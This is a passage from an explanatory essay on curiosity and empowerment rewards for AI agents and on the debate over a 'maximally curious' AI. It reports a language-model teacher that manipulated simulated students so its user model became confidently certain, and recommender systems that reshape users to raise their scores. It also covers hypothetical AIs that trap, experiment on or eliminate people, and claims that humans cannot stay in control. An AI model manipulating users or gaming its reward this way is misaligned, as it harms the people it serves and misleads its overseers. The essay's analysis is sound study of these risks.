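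*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence on a larger scale, from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, who combine elements such as fire and earth to create up to 720 things. In this study, an element's empowerment is the number of further elements it can lead to, which is 83 for "human" and 1 for "alien". Players' choices depended more on empowerment (a regression weight of 0.38) than on how rarely they had used an element (0.22). The preference for empowerment disappeared in an experimental version with scrambled pictures and meaningless names, presumably because players could no longer guess what would be useful. But the same two elements always give the same result, so players were gaining options without controlling anything random.

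In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let 24 adults and 26 children play *Crafter*, a survival game similar to *Minecraft*, without giving them a goal. Players who achieved more had higher empowerment and visited a wider variety of states, and among adults they also had higher information gain. These correlations do not show what the players wanted. The empowerment score adds up the control a player experienced over every state reached, so it tends to rise with exploration whatever the player's motive. In their description of the game, the researchers also deliberately left out variation that players could not control. This makes sense for measuring progress, but it removes most of the randomness that a player might have chosen to watch.

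None of these experiments offered people a random object and a way to stop it, but a small change to the picture task could do so. Suppose a switch made the random region's 50 pictures appear in a fixed order. Once a participant had learned the order, each click would yield no surprise or state information gain, but every picture would be as rare as before. Someone seeking state information gain should leave the switch alone, someone who wants to know what comes next should use it, and a novelty seeker should hardly care. If the switch instead froze the region on a single picture, the novelty seeker would also have a reason to leave it alone.

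## Curiosity rewards when the unpredictable objects are people

People are at least as hard to predict as wandering dots, and an agent can ask them questions. But people also respond to the agent. A student whose teacher keeps proposing experiments may start asking for them, and the teacher will then predict the student's wishes correctly. So an agent can become more certain about a person by finding out what they are like or by changing them.

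### A teacher that asks about its student

Wan and colleagues, whose simulated teacher prolonged its conversations when it could earn reward again for the same knowledge, treat a conversation as a POMDP in which the words are visible and the user's type is hidden. They assume the type stays fixed throughout, so the agent has to update its belief after each reply but doesn't have to predict changes in the type. Nobody can compute this update exactly for free text, so they use the second language model's guesses about the student as the belief. This user model does not learn during training, so the teacher can influence its estimates only through the conversation.

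The student is also a language model, which the researchers told to prefer either hands-on activities or lectures. In the sample conversations, though, the students told to prefer lectures ask for stories and games. If both types are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the student's type, and once the teacher has learned the type, it has no more curiosity reward to earn.

The teacher earned a reward for the quality of the whole conversation and a curiosity reward after each turn, such as the increase in the probability the user model assigned to the student's true type. A larger language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged which of two teachers had adapted better to the student, and chose the curious teacher over one trained on quality alone in 75% of comparisons. After about 10,000 training steps, the curious teacher had begun to ask about the student's preference in its first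 turn, while the other teacher mostly learned it only when the student happened to mention it.

Wan and colleagues present this reward as potential-based shaping, which should speed up learning without changing the best policy. But their conversations end, and the rises in probability add up to the final probability minus the initial one. A teacher therefore earns more by finishing with a more accurate picture of the student, so the reward can change the best policy. This is probably a good thing, because the quality reward ignored the student's type and by itself gave the teacher no reason to adapt.

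In the other task, an adviser recommends exercise to simulated customers. Each customer has 20 attributes, such as age, hobbies and political views, but only five affect which of eight recommendations is right. The adviser can therefore gain at most 3 bits about the right answer, and has to ask about the attributes that matter. A scripted adviser that followed a fixed tree of questions succeeded 88% of the time, which shows that a few good questions are usually enough. Wan and colleagues give no results for a trained adviser, so this task is not evidence that a curiosity reward teaches a model to ask those questions.

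### Certain of the wrong type

In a simulation, the researchers know each student's true type and can use it to compute the reward. Wan and colleagues call such a reward grounded. An ungrounded reward depends only on the user model's beliefs, whether or not they are correct. All the rewards in the room of dots were ungrounded.

Suppose a student prefers stories and the user model starts by assigning 50% probability to each of the two student types. The table compares a turn that raises the probability of the right type to 90% with one that raises the probability of the wrong type to 90%. Quantities with logarithms are in bits.

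| Curiosity reward for the turn | Grounded | 90% sure of the right type | 90% sure of the wrong type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (probability of the true type, minus one half) | yes | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Rise in accuracy | yes | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Rise in log accuracy | yes | 0.85 | −2.32 |
| Certainty (1 bit minus the entropy) | no | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Information gain (KL divergence from the previous belief) | no | 0.53 | 0.53 |

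With an ungrounded reward, the teacher earns as much for a confident mistake as for a discovery. If one of the two mistakes is easy to cause, the teacher has a reason to cause it with every student.

Something like this happened. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons in which Gemini judged each teacher to have adapted better than the teacher without a curiosity reward.

| Curiosity reward | Students who prefer stories | Students who prefer hands-on activities | Average |
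|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy | 94% | 56.5% | 75.25% |
| Rise in log accuracy | 94.5% | 53.5% | 74% |
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Information gain | 66.5% | 81.5% | 74% |
| Certainty | 0.5% | 96% | 48.25% |

With the certainty reward, the teacher did extremely well with one type of student and almost always failed the other, as one would expect if it taught everybody through hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and think the teacher was trying to convince the user model that every student was the same type. Averaging the results for the two types makes the reward look as if it had no effect.

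In one sample conversation, the student says they love stories and games. The teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning too, as if the student had said so, and proposes building experiments. The student then agrees that they learn best by doing things, and the lesson continues with a playdough model of the circulatory system. The student's replies changed even though the researchers' instruction to the student had not, and the user model receives only the replies.

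When Gemini judged general quality without knowing what the student preferred, it favoured the certainty-rewarded teacher over the one without curiosity in about 65% of pairs, despite the teacher's steering. It also favoured that teacher over each of the other curious teachers, so an evaluation based only on quality would have picked it even though it ignored half of its students.

The certainty reward may not be the only cause of this behaviour. Wan and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the teacher had no curiosity reward, and they attribute it mainly to the quality reward, which is the same for every student. If they are right, a grounded curiosity reward corrected the problem, while the certainty reward left it in place or made it worse.

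The teacher rewarded for information gain showed the same tendency, but more weakly. It beat the teacher without curiosity for both types of student. But against the teacher rewarded for the rise in log accuracy, it won 78.5% of comparisons for students who liked hands-on activities and only 8.5% for those who liked stories.

This reward has another weakness when the beliefs come from a language model. If the user model swings from 90% sure of stories to 90% sure of hands-on activities, the KL divergence is 2.54 bits, and swinging back gives another 2.54. A teacher that kept confusing the user model could collect far more than the 1 bit there is to learn. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly cannot expect to gain reward this way, but that guarantee doesn't hold for a user model that a few leading remarks can sway. If the reward is instead the rise in the user model's accuracy, the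 two swings cancel.

All of these students had a fixed type. Real users have moods, plans and opinions that change from day to day, so a reward for information about those would not run out. It would also give an assistant an incentive to unsettle users' moods, because asking about a mood it has just unsettled yields more information than asking about a steady one. No experiment appears to have tested this with people.

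### Searching for an answer that stays put

Designers also use information gain to train language models that look things up. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for retrieving documents that increased its confidence in the answer to a question.

To estimate the model's belief, they have it produce several answers with the retrieved document and several without it. Another model groups answers that imply each other, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one. The belief in an answer is the sum of the probabilities in its group. Information gain is how much the document lowers the entropy of these beliefs. If the model updates its beliefs consistently, the gains along a search add up to the total fall in uncertainty, by the same cancellation as before, so a search agent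 gets no extra reward for taking longer.

Hu and colleagues also noticed that a fall in entropy can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. In training they therefore used a grounded version:

reward = log p(correct answer | with the document) − log p(correct answer | without it)

A document that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 receives a reward of 2 bits, and one that lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05 receives −2 bits. This version compares each document with having no document, not with the previous step, so the exact cancellation no longer applies. Combined with a reward for correct final answers, the method improved average accuracy across seven question-answering benchmarks by up to 5.4% over strong alternatives.

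The search agent and the teacher can both become sure of something false. A teacher that is wrong about a student can sometimes change the student so that its belief becomes true. A search agent's queries can't change who developed the theory of relativity, so a false belief about that stays false, and anyone who knows the right answer can show that it is wrong.

### Making people easier to predict

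Grounding is harder outside a simulation because nobody has written down the user's type in advance. A designer would have to compare the system's predictions with what people later say or do, which the system may already have influenced.

Suppose a video service predicts each evening whether a viewer will choose a comedy or a documentary. The viewer switches from the previous evening's choice with probability 0.1, like the object in two cells, so predicting a repeat is best and is right 90% of the time. If the service starts to show mostly films like the previous evening's, the viewer may switch only 2% of the time. Predicting a repeat is then right 98% of the time, and the average surprise falls from 0.469 to 0.141 bits. The predictions improve only because the service has made the viewer more repetitive, without learning anything about the viewer.

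This change increases the reward for a service trained on accuracy, but reduces it for one rewarded for state information gain, because each evening's choice now reveals only 0.141 bits. The second service would get more reward by making the viewer's choices more erratic. Neither reward gives a service a reason to leave the viewer's habits as they were.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the kind of data a learning system receives, caused by the system's own decisions. Designers often train recommender systems as if recommendations had no effect on who the users are or what they like. A system trained only to do well on the next recommendation may not use its influence on users, even though doing so would raise its score later.

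Krueger and colleagues found that changing the training method can lead learners to act on the incentive. They built a test similar to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a learner can give up some reward now to improve the situation it faces next. A learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should never do this, but some did once the researchers added meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how the learners learn based on their performance. In a simulated recommender system, strong meta-learners improved their results partly by changing the users. The researchers solved the problem in the tests by regularly moving learners between environments, so that they did not benefit from the changes they had caused. Because the simulated users followed simple rules, the simulation demonstrates the incentive but cannot show how much real recommender systems change people.

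A reward for stability gives an agent a direct incentive to restrain others. Rhinehart and colleagues warn at the end of the paper that introduced IC2 that if several robots with such rewards shared a world, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to end its uncertainty about them. They also warn that, without safeguards, a robot might learn to trap or destroy living things.

They add that the robot might instead cooperate if it estimated that doing so would reduce its future uncertainty more than not cooperating. Someone who reliably keeps an agreement is predictable without being caged. But the robot would cooperate only as long as that was the better way to get predictability. The rewards have no term for the welfare of whatever the agent stabilizes, and in the *Doom* arena, monsters were stabilized by shooting them.

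The warning is about what the reward favours. The experiments do not show how likely the outcome is, because the agents had a special action for freezing dots, and the dots could not hide, bargain or resist.

### The case for a maximally curious AI

Elon Musk has drawn almost the opposite conclusion about curiosity. When he launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed making its AI "maximally curious" because he thought such an AI would want to keep humanity. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), an essay by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, quotes his central claim that "humanity is just much more interesting than not". Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI with a precise idea of good behaviour could easily flip to the opposite.

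Musk set out the argument at more length in February 2026, when the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked why Grok, xAI's language model, would care about human consciousness. He argued that an AI following its mission to understand the universe will want humanity to continue, because it has to be curious about everything in the universe, and people make Earth far more interesting than Mars, which is mostly rocks. Eliminating people, he said, would free only enough material to increase the number of robots slightly, and the robots would all be much alike. The AI would also lose the information that humanity contains and the chance to see how humanity develops.

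Musk said these were probabilities, and that trying to give an AI such a mission was better than not trying. He did not expect people to stay in charge, because he thought it foolish to assume anyone could control an intelligence so much greater than humanity's.

Musk appears to have restated the argument most recently in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson that aired on October 20, 2026. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, he again recommended curiosity and the pursuit of truth as the basis of a safe AI. He argued that a curious system would value human civilization as a specimen of evolution, and that a humanity spread over several planets would be richer in information than a dead universe. He compared people's future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom humans mostly watch from a distance rather than control.

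In February, Patel objected that being interested in the truth about physics does not make anyone good, since capable scientists worked for the Nazi and Soviet governments. Musk answered that people trapped in such a system do not necessarily believe in it. Patel also doubted that humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make from the same atoms. Musk replied that variety matters as well as numbers. That is a reason to prefer humans to a galaxy of identical robots, but Patel pointed out that an AI could build a million different kinds of robot.

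### Curiosity permits experiments

Alexander's main reply is that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. An AI that finds humans interesting might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness, or might make half of them happy and keep the other half miserable as a control group. Interest can also run out. Researchers have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to less pleasant experiments once they found out.

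Keeping a whole society intact may also be an inefficient way to study it. Alexander suggests that an AI might dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles, and from then on run simulations that need few resources. The comparison with chimpanzees does not remove this worry, since people have kept chimpanzees in laboratories as well as in reserves.

Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly this goal. Trainers can reward an AI whenever it acts curiously, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that explores jungles and distant moons might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could achieve most easily, once powerful enough, by emptying the solar system. It might be curious only about things that already exist and therefore forbid people to have children. Or it might value complexity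 by some mathematical measure on which random noise scores higher than humanity.

Alexander shares Musk's unease about programming the morals of one culture into an AI, and would welcome an AI that had understanding the universe among its goals. But he would first build AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be curious, then tell it to stop if it began experimenting on people, whereas an AI built to be curious above all would have no reason to obey. He also thinks that if goals tended to flip into their opposites, a curious AI would be just as vulnerable, and might come to prefer moon rocks to people.

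### What "interesting" would have to mean

The argument turns on what makes something interesting, and the rewards in the earlier experiments give that word several exact meanings.

People may be interesting because nobody can predict what they will do next. This idea is closest to Musk's wish to see how humanity develops, and the matching reward is state information gain. In one result that supports him, the information-gain agent in the *Doom* arena kept a nearby monster in view instead of shooting it. As in Musk's argument about humanity, the agent could learn nothing more from a monster once it was dead.

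But the agent in the arena could not make the monsters more erratic. A powerful AI would have many ways to unsettle people, and this reward would give it a reason to use them. Leaving people alone in a reserve would be its best choice only if every available way of disturbing them lost it more information than it gained.

State information gain also gives no special weight to people. An agent gains 10 bits each time it observes someone picking at random among 1,024 possible actions, but 200 bits each time it observes the screen of 200 random pixels, if its model stores the pixels as part of the world. An agent with this reward could therefore prefer noise to humanity, like the AI Alexander describes. Musk's remark that identical robots would be dull applies only to robots whose behaviour is easy to predict.

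People might instead be interesting because an AI does not yet know the laws of human behaviour. An agent rewarded for model information gain would not be distracted by noise, but its interest in each further person would decline. Suppose it wants to know how common some yes-or-no trait is, and at first considers every frequency equally likely. Each person it examines is then like one flip of a coin of unknown bias:

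| People examined | Information about how common the trait is |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 bits |
| 10,000 | 6.0 bits |
| 1 million | 9.4 bits |
| 8 billion | 15.8 bits |

The first 10,000 people provide more than a third of what the agent could learn about this trait from all of humanity. We can't infer from the table how soon an AI would lose interest, because there is far more to learn about people than one trait and, unlike coins, people affect each other. The table does show why Alexander's few thousand dissections could satisfy much of a curiosity about general laws. This reward also favours experiments over observation whenever an experiment would distinguish between the AI's hypotheses faster.

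On a third reading, an AI understands people when it can say with confidence what they are doing. A reward for that is a certainty reward, and if the AI also has to keep the world in familiar states, the reward resembles niche creation. These two rewards led agents to freeze dots and shoot monsters. An AI in Alexander's emptied solar system would score perfectly on both, because there would be nothing left for it to be unsure about.

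None of these rewards always favours watching people and otherwise leaving them alone. Whether an agent does so depends on what else it could do or watch in its world.

This weakens Musk's argument but doesn't settle what a real AI would do. The comparison assumes an agent that maximizes one formula exactly. Grok is a language model trained largely on human writing, so its curiosity may be closer to the ordinary human kind, which usually comes with scruples about experimenting on people. In that case, the scruples would protect humanity, not the curiosity. Alexander's point that we can't tell from training which kind of curiosity an AI has acquired also applies here. Musk's answer, as he told Patel, is that xAI was working on tools to look inside a model and trace where its thinking went wrong.

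In an interview that aired on December 1, 2026, according to a second Huxiu translation under the same main title (2026), Musk recalled a different goal for AI, proposed years earlier at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. The AI would maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, as long as people did not harm each other. This resembles an empowerment reward, except that it counts people's options instead of the agent's.

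An AI with this goal would lose reward both by locking people in and by interfering at random with what they do, because either would reduce what they can reliably bring about. It would still have to decide how to count people's options when billions of them can limit each other's, and whether a choice that someone values should count for more than one that nobody would make.
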